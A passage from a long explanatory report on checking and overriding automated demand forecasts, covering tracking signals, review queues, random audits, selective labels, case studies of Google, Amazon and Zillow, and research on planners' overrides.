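| 7 | 125 | +25 | 5.14 | 12.21 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 120 | +20 | 6.62 | 12.99 | **0.51** |

The signal passes 0.5 on day 8, the fourth day of higher demand, and the program flags the product. A one-day spike in sales to 160 on day 5 would have raised the signal only to 0.40, too low for a flag.

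A limit of 0.4 would have produced the flag a day earlier. It would also produce more false alarms, because chance sometimes gives several errors in a row the same sign. Gardner (1985), in *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, compared Trigg's signal with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which divides the sum of all past errors by the smoothed absolute error. To make the comparison fair, he set the limits so that each signal gave a false alarm about once in 100 periods. He then simulated 1,000 series, added a jump in demand to each, and counted the periods until the flag. These are the average delays with an α of 0.1 for both the forecasts and the signals.

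| Jump in demand, in standard deviations | CUSUM | Trigg's signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.1 periods | 56.9 periods |
| 1.0 | 8.4 | 12.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

CUSUM detects small jumps in demand much faster than Trigg's signal because it adds up all past errors at full weight. Trigg's signal often falls back before it reaches the alarm limit, even though the forecasts haven't caught up with demand. Gardner therefore recommends CUSUM for expensive or fast-selling items, where a small change calls for action. He prefers Trigg's signal for cheap, slow-selling items because, by the review rule, a small change in those isn't worth anyone's time.

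Three years later, *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) found the opposite: Trigg's type of signal was substantially better under new performance measures. It also found that published limits can give false alarm rates substantially different from those stated. In Gardner's own results, with an α of 0.1 in the signal, the limit that gave one false alarm in 100 periods was 0.47 when the forecasts also used 0.1, but 0.36 when they used 0.3. A company should therefore set the limit by replaying its own sales history and counting the flags, rather than copying a published limit.

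A signal that raises one false alarm in 100 periods will raise 10,000 a day if a retailer applies it daily to a million products. Inventory software has nevertheless long included such signals. SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model* describes a program that divides the sum of errors by the average absolute error and compares the result with a limit stored for each article.

Tracking signals also miss errors that cancel out. If a forecast is 60 units too high one day and 60 too low the next, the signal stays low even if the forecast is useless. Finding this fault requires comparing the size of the errors with the size of those another method would have made.

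### Facebook's analyst-in-the-loop scheme

Taylor and Letham built such a comparison into the Facebook system they described. The program backtests each series from several past dates, producing what they call simulated historical forecasts. For a forecast that looks 180 days ahead, it spaces these cutoff dates 90 days apart. More frequent cutoffs would take more computing time and add little information, because forecasts made a day apart have nearly identical errors.

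The program runs benchmark forecasts from the same dates. The simplest ones repeat the last value or the average of the series, and others use standard automatic methods. The scheme uses the errors to identify three kinds of likely problem.

| What the program finds | Likely cause | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast has large errors relative to the benchmarks | The model does not suit the series | Adjusts the trend or the seasonal pattern |
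| Every method has large errors on the same date | An outlier in the data | Removes it |
| The error rises sharply from one cutoff date to the next | The process behind the data has changed | Marks the date of the change, or models the periods before and after it separately |

The first condition would catch the forecast that swings between 60 too high and 60 too low, as long as a benchmark did better. The second distinguishes errors caused by the model from errors that any method would make. If a data feed fails and the database records no sales on 3 May, every method will miss that day, and changing the model to fit it won't help.

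Flagged forecasts go to an analyst in order of priority, and the analyst changes the model instead of typing in a new number. In Facebook's Prophet software, an analyst who knows little statistics can enter the size of the market, the date of a product launch or a list of holidays, and can adjust how readily the trend changes. The correction carries over to later forecasts of the same series, so one review can improve many forecasts, and L in the review rule covers them all. A mistaken change to the model lasts just as long, which makes H larger too.

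Taylor and Letham found that removing outliers and marking dates of change corrected most of the problems they met. They don't say how large an error or how sharp a rise should trigger a flag, and they give no formula for the priority order. They also had "only anecdotal empirical evidence" that analysts' changes might improve accuracy. The scheme is a sensible way to find faults that already show in the history, but it cannot flag a café's forecast for next month on the grounds that the office block next door is about to close.

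Event forecasts rarely have a history to replay, and backtests of language models suffer from leakage. Flags for event forecasts therefore have to use other signs, such as a source that doesn't support the claim attached to it or a wide gap between two forecasters. At Google, Olavson's team flags significant gaps between different models' forecasts because long-range outcomes arrive too late to help. A language model can also decide which forecasts to flag, but its error rates need to be measured like those of any other flagger.

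### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company has a million forecasts and 1% of them are bad. Its flagger catches 90% of the bad ones and clears 90% of the good ones.

| | Bad forecasts | Good forecasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 99,000 | 108,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 891,000 | 892,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 108,000 flags, or about 8%, are correct. Good forecasts outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so mistakenly flagging a small share of the good ones produces more flags than catching a large share of the bad ones. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

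Reading every flag at five minutes each would take 9,000 hours and might leave the company with more bad forecasts than before. If reviewers repaired half of the bad forecasts and spoiled 5% of the good ones, they would repair 4,500 and spoil 4,950, a net increase of 450 bad forecasts. Yu and colleagues prove that sending cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on those cases. In the river study, they calculated a break-even accuracy of about 93%.

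Catching more bad forecasts would hardly help, as the next table shows.

| Bad forecasts caught | Good forecasts cleared | Flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 108,000 | 8% |
| 100% | 90% | 109,000 | 9% |
| 90% | 99% | 18,900 | 48% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 9,990 | 90% |

With 99% of good forecasts cleared, the same reviewers would still repair 4,500 but spoil only 495.

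Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects network break-ins. He imagined a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, the site would get 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected the security officer to learn to ignore them all, even if there was time to investigate each one. He had no experiments on network security, but he took studies of power stations, mills and ships to suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

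A planner who opens a dozen flagged forecasts and finds one fault could become less attentive to later flags. The chance that a reviewer repairs a bad forecast, r, depends partly on her attention, so many false flags make each correct flag less useful.

### Putting the queue in order

A company that cannot review every flagged forecast has to decide which to review first. The obvious order starts with the forecast most likely to be bad, and the table lists four invented examples in that order. The expected saving from a review is the chance that the forecast is bad, times the loss a bad forecast would cause, times the chance that the reviewer fixes it. For simplicity, this leaves out the risk that the reviewer makes a good forecast worse.

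| Flagged forecast | Chance it is bad | Loss if used | Chance of repair | Expected saving | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas in one shop | 60% | $40 | 50% | $12 | 5 minutes |
| A port strike by 1 March | 30% | $20,000 | 5% | $300 | 2 hours |
| Sunscreen in one region | 25% | $2,000 | 80% | $400 | 5 minutes |
| Sofas nationwide | 5% | $50,000 | 40% | $1,000 | 1 hour |

A reviewer who worked down this list for 65 minutes would finish the umbrellas, run out of time on the strike and save $12. Ranking by expected saving puts the sofas first and the umbrellas last. Yu and colleagues prove that this order is the best possible if every review takes equally long, in which case each further review would save no more than the one before it. Review times differ here, so the forecasts should be ranked by expected saving per minute. Sunscreen then comes first at $80 a minute, followed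 by the sofas at about $17, and the reviewer saves $1,400 in the same 65 minutes.

The strike forecast falls down the list because the reviewer probably knows little that the software doesn't. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested how much this matters using 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and there was time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone selected about 142 wrong answers, but only about 43 of them could be repaired from the available evidence. Ranking by risk, repairability and impact selected 144 wrong answers, of which 102 were repairable.

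Those results came from a simulation in which Park and colleagues planted the errors and set a rule for which ones a reviewer could repair. No human reviewers took part. Their ranking skipped every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, and when they weighted errors by severity, it left more harm than the ranking by risk did. Where a reviewer can withdraw a forecast without knowing the right answer, a serious error may deserve attention even if nobody can repair it.

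A team that reviews a fixed number of forecasts a day needs only a good ranking, but one that reviews everything above a risk threshold also needs calibrated probabilities. In the river study, a model trained to predict the software's errors ranked them slightly better than the software's own confidence did, with an area under the curve of 0.889 against 0.869. Yet using it led to a higher total loss, 0.567 review-equivalents a day against 0.416, mostly because it sent 44% of days to a reviewer instead of 31%. Yu and colleagues had only 1,195 examples from which to estimate risks close to the 1% threshold.

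### Random audits and the rule of three

In the base-rate example, 1,000 of the 892,000 unflagged forecasts are bad. Reviewing more flagged forecasts will never reveal them, so the company also has to review a random sample of the unflagged ones.

Often the reviewers will find nothing wrong, and the rule of three gives the most that a company can conclude from that. If a fraction e of forecasts is bad, the chance that n independent samples contain no bad ones is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives approximately

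e = 3 ÷ n

If a sample of 300 unflagged forecasts contains no bad ones, the company can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of all unflagged forecasts are bad. In the example, that could still mean up to 8,920 bad forecasts. The actual rate in the example is about 0.11%, and a sample of 300 would miss every bad forecast 71% of the time. To lower the bound to 0.1%, a company needs a sample of about 2,995 with no bad forecasts, by the exact calculation in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. Reviewing that many at five minutes each takes about 250 hours. If a sample of n forecasts contains one bad one, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n.

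As with track records, the samples must be independent, so the company should not draw them all from one warehouse. The auditors must also be able to recognise a bad forecast. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms when they report none. If auditors miss half of the bad forecasts they read, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n.

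A company should set a limit on the error rate before it sees the test results. It then looks for a flagging threshold that keeps unflagged errors below that limit without sending reviewers more than they can read. If no threshold does both, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* rules out both running the software unsupervised and relaxing the limit after the test.

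### How reviewing only flagged forecasts distorts the record

Each review labels a forecast good or bad, and the company can use these labels to improve the flagger. If reviewers see only flagged forecasts, the labels are misleading. In the base-rate example, 8% of reviewed forecasts are bad, compared with 1% of all forecasts. The flagger also appears to have caught every bad forecast, because nobody reviewed the 1,000 it missed.

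If those 1,000 were all for newly launched products, a flagger retrained on the reviews would have no example of a bad forecast for a new product. If the company also counted unreviewed forecasts as good, retraining would make the flagger worse by teaching it to treat forecasts for new products as safe.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, which arises when past decisions hide the true outcome in some cases (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). A court cannot observe whether a defendant it kept in jail would have reoffended if released. Shops have the same problem even though they score their forecasts daily. If a shop orders 100 umbrellas because the forecast was 100, and sells them all by noon, its records will show a perfect forecast whether customers wanted 100 or 300.

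Random audits fill the gap if the company records how it chose each forecast for review. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), on researchers' use of AI to label records, recommends that a person read all the flagged records and a random sample of the rest, then use the errors in the sample to correct for the unread records. In the base-rate example, reviewers might read all 108,000 flagged forecasts and a random 1% of the others. If they recognised every bad forecast, they would find 9,000 in the first group and about ten in the second. Each of the ten stands for 100 like it, so the estimated total is 9,000 + 10 × 100, or 10,000. The sample could easily contain as few as five or as many as fifteen bad forecasts by chance, but the estimate would still be between 9,500 and 10,500.

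The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both random and targeted checks. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how it audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year, almost line by line, and runs narrower audits of returns that look suspicious. The IRS scores returns for risk using a model fitted only to the random audits. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and there is pressure to run fewer of them.

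Henderson and colleagues used past audit data to simulate what would happen if the tax authority always audited the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. That policy collected plenty of money, but its estimates of underpayment across all taxpayers were substantially biased. Even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias. They also designed a method that gives risky returns a higher chance of selection but leaves every return some chance, then weights each audited return by one divided by its chance. The resulting estimates are unbiased, and the method recovered about as much money as the alternatives, though its estimates varied more from sample to sample. A forecasting team could choose which forecasts to audit in the same way if it records each forecast's chance of selection when it draws the sample.

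## What companies report about their own forecasting systems

Google, Amazon and Zillow have all run large forecasting systems whose histories have become public through company statements, former staff or shareholder lawsuits. Google tried to take people out of an important forecast, then brought them back. Amazon automated routine ordering, which its retail managers no longer handle. Zillow, an online property marketplace, used forecasts to decide what to pay for houses, and closed that business in 2021 after overpaying for thousands of them.

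### Tactical and strategic forecasts

Olavson, who forecasts demand for Google's servers and data centres, places forecasting problems on a scale from tactical to strategic, according to their purpose, how far ahead they extend, how often they change and how uncertain they are. A tactical forecast covers a short period and is usually one of many, such as next month's need for each of several hundred parts. The next update soon replaces it, so correcting it gains little. Olavson would still allow an occasional adjustment when there are few enough forecasts and somebody has important information that the software lacks. A strategic forecast is made rarely, extends years ahead and is used to commit a lot of money, so it is worth hours of review.

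The forecasts at the two ends of the scale also differ in how much evidence there is to check them. Software that forecasts hundreds of parts can use the data from all of them to set the width of its ranges. The forecast that most deserves checking, Google's forecast of its need for data-centre space, has the least evidence because it covers a single worldwide series with a short history.

Olavson compares forecasts that rest on different ideas of what drives growth. For data centres, his team might produce one from expected revenue, one from trends in computing and storage, and one from past use of electrical capacity. The team proposes one forecast, usually the one it expects to need the fewest changes, and uses the others as benchmarks. A benchmark can also test the proposed range, which is probably too narrow if a plausible scenario falls outside it. Olavson won't simply give managers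 all three forecasts, because someone would still have to choose among them. He also doesn't want to merge them into one model, because it would learn from the past how much weight to give each and so couldn't help anyone judge whether the future will be different.

### Google's server forecasts

Google stocks components so that it can build servers quickly when internal customers such as Search, Cloud and YouTube need them. Originally, the teams that bought the parts worked from the customers' forecasts of how many machines they would want. Finance had its own figures, which often differed from the customers' by a factor of two in annual planning. Nobody had a procedure for reconciling them, and the disagreement often lasted longer than the time available to order parts, which was more than six months for some components.

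The buyers had to guess, risking a shortage if they discounted the customers' forecast and a surplus if they raised the finance figure. They ended up with both, because total orders were too high and the mix of parts was wrong. Customers who couldn't count on deliveries then kept large reserves of idle machines.

Google's first remedy was to remove people from the forecast altogether. Data scientists built a statistical forecast for each category of component and worked out which quantile to stock up to in order to deliver on time. They spent several quarters improving the models, but Google never used them because the forecast ranges were so wide that Google would have needed three times as much safety stock (stock held in case demand exceeds the forecast).

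The ranges were wide because past demand included sudden jumps when a customer launched a product or changed the design of its machines. Suppose customers needed 1,000 of a part in 22 of the last 24 months and 3,000 in the two months when products launched. If a planner has only the sales history and wants to cover demand in 95% of months, they have to stock 3,000 every month. A planner who hears about launches in advance can stock 3,000 for those months and 1,000 for the rest. Google's customers often knew when a jump was coming, but the automated forecast could not use that information.

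Olavson reports that in the third version, customers submit machine-readable forecasts, and data scientists compare them with statistical benchmark forecasts. The data scientists also switched from forecasting individual components to forecasting the computing and storage load at each data centre, which was steadier and easier to compare with customers' plans.

| | Customers' forecasts | Statistical forecast alone | Customers' forecasts checked against benchmarks |
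|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stock | 1x | 3x (calculated, never held) | 0.6x |
| Surplus parts from forecasts that ran too high | About 30% of the forecast | 0 (hypothetical) | 0 |
| On-time delivery | Poor | Good (hypothetical) | Good |

Olavson marks the surplus and delivery results in the middle column as hypothetical, and the 3x is likewise a calculation of the safety stock the plan would have required. Google's actual safety stock therefore changed only once, falling from 1x to 0.6x. The fivefold gap between 3x and 0.6x compares a hypothetical figure with an actual one.

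It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from combining human and statistical forecasts, because other things changed too. The statistical forecasts got better when the team switched to forecasting load, customers and finance began to meet every month, and Google learned that most customers, most of the time, wanted protection against a much narrower range of demand than the automated forecast had assumed. Stock can fall because forecasts improve or because people accept less protection, and Olavson doesn't separate the two. His team could have done so by calculating how much stock the new load forecasts alone would have required over the same months.

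### Agreeing on one number

The monthly meetings produce a consensus forecast of record, with a base and a high version for the next four quarters, and everyone who buys parts uses the high one. Google judges the forecast by the version in effect when orders had to be placed. If a chip takes six months to arrive, the forecast for July is judged on January's version, even if it was corrected in May. Staff trace serious shortages and surpluses back to that earlier version.

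When a customer's forecast differs widely from the statistical one, the approvers wait for an explanation that everybody understands, which can take several rounds. Sometimes they accept that the customer knows about something the history doesn't contain. In other cases the data scientists remove a one-off event from the history or adjust the model, or the two forecasts converge.

Olavson calls the explanation "a good story", but the weakness of the procedure is that people can tell a good story about a bad forecast. He warns that customers' forecasts can be aspirational or generalise from too little experience. The best safeguard would be to check afterwards whether the consensus was closer to actual demand than the benchmark was in the cases where approvers accepted a gap. Olavson says that the process reduced the consensus forecast's bias, but he doesn't report how the forecast compared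 with the benchmark.

The people who approve the forecast suffer when it is too high or too low. Customers feel shortages most, and finance worries about the cost of surplus capacity. The operations teams, who carry out the plan, mediate between them. If customers alone approved the forecast, it would probably rise, because somebody else would pay for the spare parts. Formal contracts that share the risk between buyer and supplier could serve the same purpose, but Olavson finds them cumbersome and hard to set up.

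He also recommends release notes with each new forecast to explain its main risks and what has changed. These are useful because forecasts tend to reach people they weren't written for. When demand differs significantly from the forecast, the data scientist carries out a post-mortem. The team also publishes accuracy scores, but these come late.

All of this takes a lot of staff time, which makes sense for a company with a handful of forecasts worth millions of dollars each, but not for a product like sunscreen.

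### Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel"

Amazon's vendor managers used to decide how much of a brand's detergent to buy, what to pay for it and which warehouses should hold it. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes how the company automated these decisions. Senior managers began considering automation in 2012, under the name Project Yoda, and hired Ralf Herbrich to lead the machine-learning work. Textbook methods worked well for perhaps 1,000 high-selling products, but Amazon had 20 million to forecast, many of which sold only occasionally.

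Herbrich's team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the result with what Amazon's staff had ordered. This is a fairer comparison than Google's, because both sets of orders were for the same year's demand. But a team that tries many formulas on one year may pick one that happens to suit that year, and sales records don't show demand that went unmet because the staff ordered too little. Neither Kantrowitz's extract nor the press coverage of the programme gives error rates.

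Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon displayed them in the software that vendor managers used for ordering. The managers could still change the numbers. Bloomberg's *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018) gives the example of a brand that told Amazon about an upcoming advertising campaign so that the manager could order more than the software suggested.

Amazon then gradually withdrew this freedom. In 2015 the project became Hands off the Wheel, and senior managers soon set high targets for the share of decisions left to the software. Staff had to justify overriding it, and some changes needed approval from a category manager, who ran a section of the shop. According to Bloomberg's sources, the pressure to automate made people reluctant to intervene.

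These sources say that Amazon tightened the rules as the software proved accurate, which is a sensible order. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model", but she also told Kantrowitz that managers like her could no longer decide what to order for a big holiday. Once a company has set a target for leaving the software alone, a low rate of overrides no longer shows that staff agree with it, because they may be avoiding an awkward conversation with a category manager. The rule also discourages useful changes along with pointless ones, unless the approver can tell them apart.

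The advertising campaign in Bloomberg's example is the same kind of information as a product launch at Google. Google set up a monthly meeting to collect such information, but Amazon could hardly do that for 20 million products. It takes less work to let the people who have the information enter it directly. Bloomberg reports that brands proposing short sales, known as lightning deals, stopped calling their vendor manager and instead entered the offer in an online portal. Software then decided whether to accept it and how many units to buy.

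Amazon staff continued to check the system through its input data. When it failed on white socks, which should be easy to forecast, Herbrich ordered a review of that data. According to TheWrap, the reviewers found 58,000 colour categories, and variant spellings had made the forecasts inaccurate. Standardising the colours solved the problem. A vendor manager with full override rights could have corrected the order for one brand of white socks, but other products with misspelled colours would still have had bad forecasts. Analysts in Taylor and Letham's scheme at Facebook make the same kind of lasting correction.

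On its corporate website, Amazon presents the programme as a way to move employees to new products without cutting jobs. The accounts of its success come mostly from people who built it or worked under it. These accounts show that a retailer can operate using forecasts that nobody reads, but they don't show whether Amazon's orders got better or worse when it restricted overrides, or by how much.

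### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow Offers, which began in 2018, bought houses directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. To set its offer, Zillow started with the Zestimate, its automated estimate of a house's current value. A pricing expert adjusted this figure, and then software predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. The resale could be more than six months away, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

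Even small errors mattered to Zillow. Its chief operating officer told investors that the company wanted to keep the profit or loss on each house within about 2%, or $8,000 either way on a $400,000 house.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had written down the value of its houses by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get, and it expected to lose another $240–265 million the next quarter. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed house prices, which he said were far less predictable than the company had expected.

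Shareholders who sued Zillow gave a different account, and the ruling in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) records it. The judge had to assume at that stage that their allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that they were. The shareholders alleged that Zillow had been missing its targets for buying houses and had started Project Ketchup to buy more. They said managers added "overlays" averaging 4–8% to offers in the summer of 2021, raising them above the prices that both the software and the pricing analysts had indicated. By their account, purchases went from an average of 1,823 houses a quarter to 7,359.

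Before then, staff had used their power over prices mainly to check individual houses. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021) reported that the company had hired more than 100 analysts to compare the software's figures with recent sales nearby, which reduced the risk of overpaying. The Real Deal's *Hubris vs machines vs humans* (2021) likewise describes pricing specialists who resolved discrepancies in valuations. In February 2021 Zillow began basing initial offers in some areas directly on the Zestimate, without a pricing expert. If the shareholders are right, managers raised prices across the board a few months after the company had removed people who knew about particular houses from part of the process.

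The size of the loss fits the shareholders' account. Zillow had disclosed that it overpaid by an average of 5–7%, about the same as the overlays, according to a later ruling that Zillow Group (2026) included in its appeal to the US Supreme Court. On a $400,000 house, that would be $20,000–28,000.

But the match doesn't prove that the software's own prices were right. Suppose half of its valuations are 5% too high, half are 5% too low, and owners know what their houses are worth. Owners will accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so the company will overpay by 5% on every house it buys, even though its valuations are correct on average. A buyer therefore has to measure its error on the houses it bought. The Zestimate's published accuracy covers a much wider set of houses and concerns their present value instead of their price months later.

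Delays probably added to the losses. To save money, Zillow gave contractors less work and paid them less, and many began to turn down its jobs. Zillow told its staff that holding a house cost $225 a day, according to an employee's account in Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021). At that rate, five extra weeks would cost almost $8,000, and Zillow would sell the house later than its price forecast had assumed.

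Zillow's lawyers argued that an overlay was no different from any other adjustment to its pricing models. Whether that is true depends on how managers chose the size of the overlay. In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made almost 6% on each house, partly because prices had risen, and according to the shareholders' own complaint, it had been underestimating how fast they would rise. An overlay fitted to those errors would be a form of recalibration and, like other recalibrations, could become outdated when the market slowed. If managers instead chose the figure to meet a buying target, it was not a forecast of what the houses would sell for. A company can distinguish the two kinds of overlay by recording the software's forecast, the analyst's change and the final offer separately, and scoring the first two against the sale price.

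In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay shareholders $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). A judge still has to approve the settlement, and no court will decide between the two accounts unless it falls through. Each side had reason to favour its own account. Unpredictable house prices are a less embarrassing explanation for a company than a decision to overpay, while the shareholders could win only by showing that Zillow had misled them.

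In August 2021, three months before the closure, Zillow's finance chief credited its faster buying partly to progress in strengthening its pricing models. According to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026), the company later argued that claiming progress was not the same as claiming accuracy, and that the press and analysts had already reported its forecasting difficulties seven times. Even so, anyone relying on Zillow's own statements that August would have thought its automation was succeeding.

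### Recent accounts and their missing figures

Companies usually choose when to describe their forecasting and which results to include, and they have little reason to publicise a failure unless the law requires it. Readers can allow for this more easily if a company reports how many forecasts its software produced, how many people reviewed and how many they changed. Suppose a retailer's software produces 100,000 forecasts a week, and staff review 2,000 and change 500. The retailer then uses 98% of the forecasts without review, and one review in four leads to a change. If staff changed 1,900 of the 2,000, either the retailer would be very good at selecting forecasts that need correction, or reviewers would be changing them out of habit. Comparing the original and changed forecasts with actual outcomes would show which explanation was right.

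Best, the chief executive of Centaur Dynamics, described a more recent system in an accountancy magazine in March 2025. An unnamed global retailer tested AI sales forecasts alongside its existing models in five regions, and errors fell by 18%. Managers could override the forecasts but had to record their reasons. Running both methods on the same sales is good practice, but Best doesn't give any of the three figures, or say how long the trial lasted or whether the 18% includes the managers' changes. He also uses the case to promote his own method for building trust in AI.

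Sellers of forecasting software make broader claims. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advertises AI agents that sort through thousands of exceptions and pass only the most important to planners. A buyer would need to know how many bad forecasts the agents fail to pass on, but the advertisement doesn't include that figure. Like Best's article, the advertisement is a vendor's claim and weak evidence that such a system works.

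Even complete figures wouldn't show what caused an improvement. Companies tend to overhaul their forecasting after a bad year, and the next year is often better whatever they do. They also tend to change the software, staff and meetings together, as Google did. A company that introduces a new system gradually could avoid much of this problem by choosing at random which product lines get it first. For the first few months, the other lines would show what would have happened without it. To find out whether the reviewers help, the company could give every product line the new software and choose at random which lines' forecasts the reviewers may change.

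## Records of planners overriding the machine

Amazon restricted its managers' overrides but published no figures on whether the overrides had helped. Other companies have given researchers records of the software's forecast, the planner's changed version and the eventual sales, so researchers can work out whether an override made the forecast more accurate.

### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is the change in accuracy that one step of a forecasting process brings over the step before it. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, defines it as

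value added = error before the step − error after the step

To measure whether a planner's override helped, subtract the forecast's error after the override from its error before. Both errors must be for the same product, forecast date and outcome. A positive figure means the override helped. SAS's *Forecast value added* (2013) points out that ordinary error figures don't show whether a step helped. A team whose forecasts miss by 20% on average may have started with software forecasts that missed by 15%.

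The comparison usually begins with a naive forecast, which repeats the latest sales figure and takes no effort to produce. The table shows four weeks of invented sunscreen sales. In week 4, the planner had heard that a rival shop would be closed.

| Week | Naive forecast | Software | After override | Actual sales | Value added by software | Value added by override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 560 | 600 | 550 | +40 | −40 |
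| 2 | 550 | 570 | 600 | 580 | +20 | −10 |
| 3 | 580 | 590 | 620 | 600 | +10 | −10 |
| 4 | 600 | 610 | 900 | 850 | +10 | +190 |

The override made the forecast worse in three weeks out of four, yet it improved accuracy by an average of 32.5 units a week, more than the software's 20. A manager who counted successes would therefore ban overrides, even though the average error would justify keeping them. The best policy would have been to keep only the one override that helped, which would have raised the average improvement to 47.5 units.

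### Four supply-chain companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), by Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos, is a widely cited study of real overrides. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer, all based in Britain. Overrides improved accuracy on average at every company except the retailer. Their working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the fullest figures.

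The three manufacturers forecast sales a month ahead, and their planners changed between 61% and 92% of the software's forecasts. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that this took 17 meetings a month and about 80 hours of managers' time at the drug company. The retailer's four forecasters were responsible for more than 26,000 forecasts a week, and they changed roughly one in ten of those in the study.

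Fildes and colleagues divided each error by actual sales so that bestsellers would not dominate the results. They then calculated the median error and a mean that excluded the most extreme 2%.

| Overrides | Number | Naive, mean error | Software, mean error | After override, mean error | Software, median error | After override, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
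| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Downward overrides helped everywhere. The manufacturers' upward overrides reduced the median error but raised the mean by more than ten percentage points, because a few were extremely damaging. Percentage errors somewhat exaggerate the contrast between downward and upward overrides, because a forecast can be too low by at most 100% of actual sales but too high by any amount.

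The naive forecast, which repeats last week's sales, beat the retailer's software in all of these groups. When the retailer's planners lowered a forecast, they cut the mean error by 12.4 points, but the software's error had been 16.4 points higher than the naive forecast's, so the planners were partly making up for poor software. Fildes and colleagues found that none of the four companies had tuned its software properly, and better software would leave planners less to correct.

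Among the manufacturers, upward and downward overrides together lowered the mean error by 3.6 points. A ban on upward overrides would have raised the gain to about 9 points, well over twice what the companies achieved, averaged across all 7,405 forecasts that their planners changed. Fildes and Goodwin put the gain at more than 20 points, but their figure averages over the downward overrides alone.

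### Direction, size and optimism

An override in the right direction improves a forecast if it is less than twice the size needed. If the software forecasts 600 and the company sells 640, any figure between 600 and 680 is an improvement. An override in the wrong direction always makes the forecast worse. In Fildes and Goodwin's example, a planner raises a forecast of 600 to 650 and the company sells 580, so the error grows from 20 to 70.

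| Overrides | Right direction, too small | Right direction, too large | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 33.6% | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.5% | 25.2% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 17.0% | 32.4% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 46.3% | 33.2% | 20.5% |

About 66% of the manufacturers' upward overrides and 83% of the retailer's left the forecast above actual sales. Planners with no bias would be too high about half the time. Fildes and colleagues attribute much of the excess to optimism, which enthusiastic sales and marketing staff may encourage. They also checked whether planners had merely expected the effect of a promotion too early. If so, planners who adjusted a forecast in the wrong direction should usually get the direction right the next time. But when the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast the month after such a mistake, they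 were wrong again 43% of the time.

Larger overrides were more likely to be in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' upward overrides, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. At the retailer, the figures were 61% and 36%. Fildes and Goodwin argue that a large change takes courage, so planners make one only when they have good information. Forbidding small overrides mainly saves time. When Fildes and colleagues removed the smallest half from the later part of the records, accuracy did not generally improve, because small changes do little damage and many of the downward ones help a little.

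Another explanation for the retailer's very poor results is that its forecasters often weren't estimating likely sales. When the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the busiest weeks. An upper quantile like this should lie above actual sales most of the time, so quantile loss would be a fairer way to score it. But the retailer had never decided what risk of running out it would accept, so nobody could say which quantile 550 was supposed to be. Other managers could also mistake 550 for expected demand and add their own safety margin.

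### Why planners intervene

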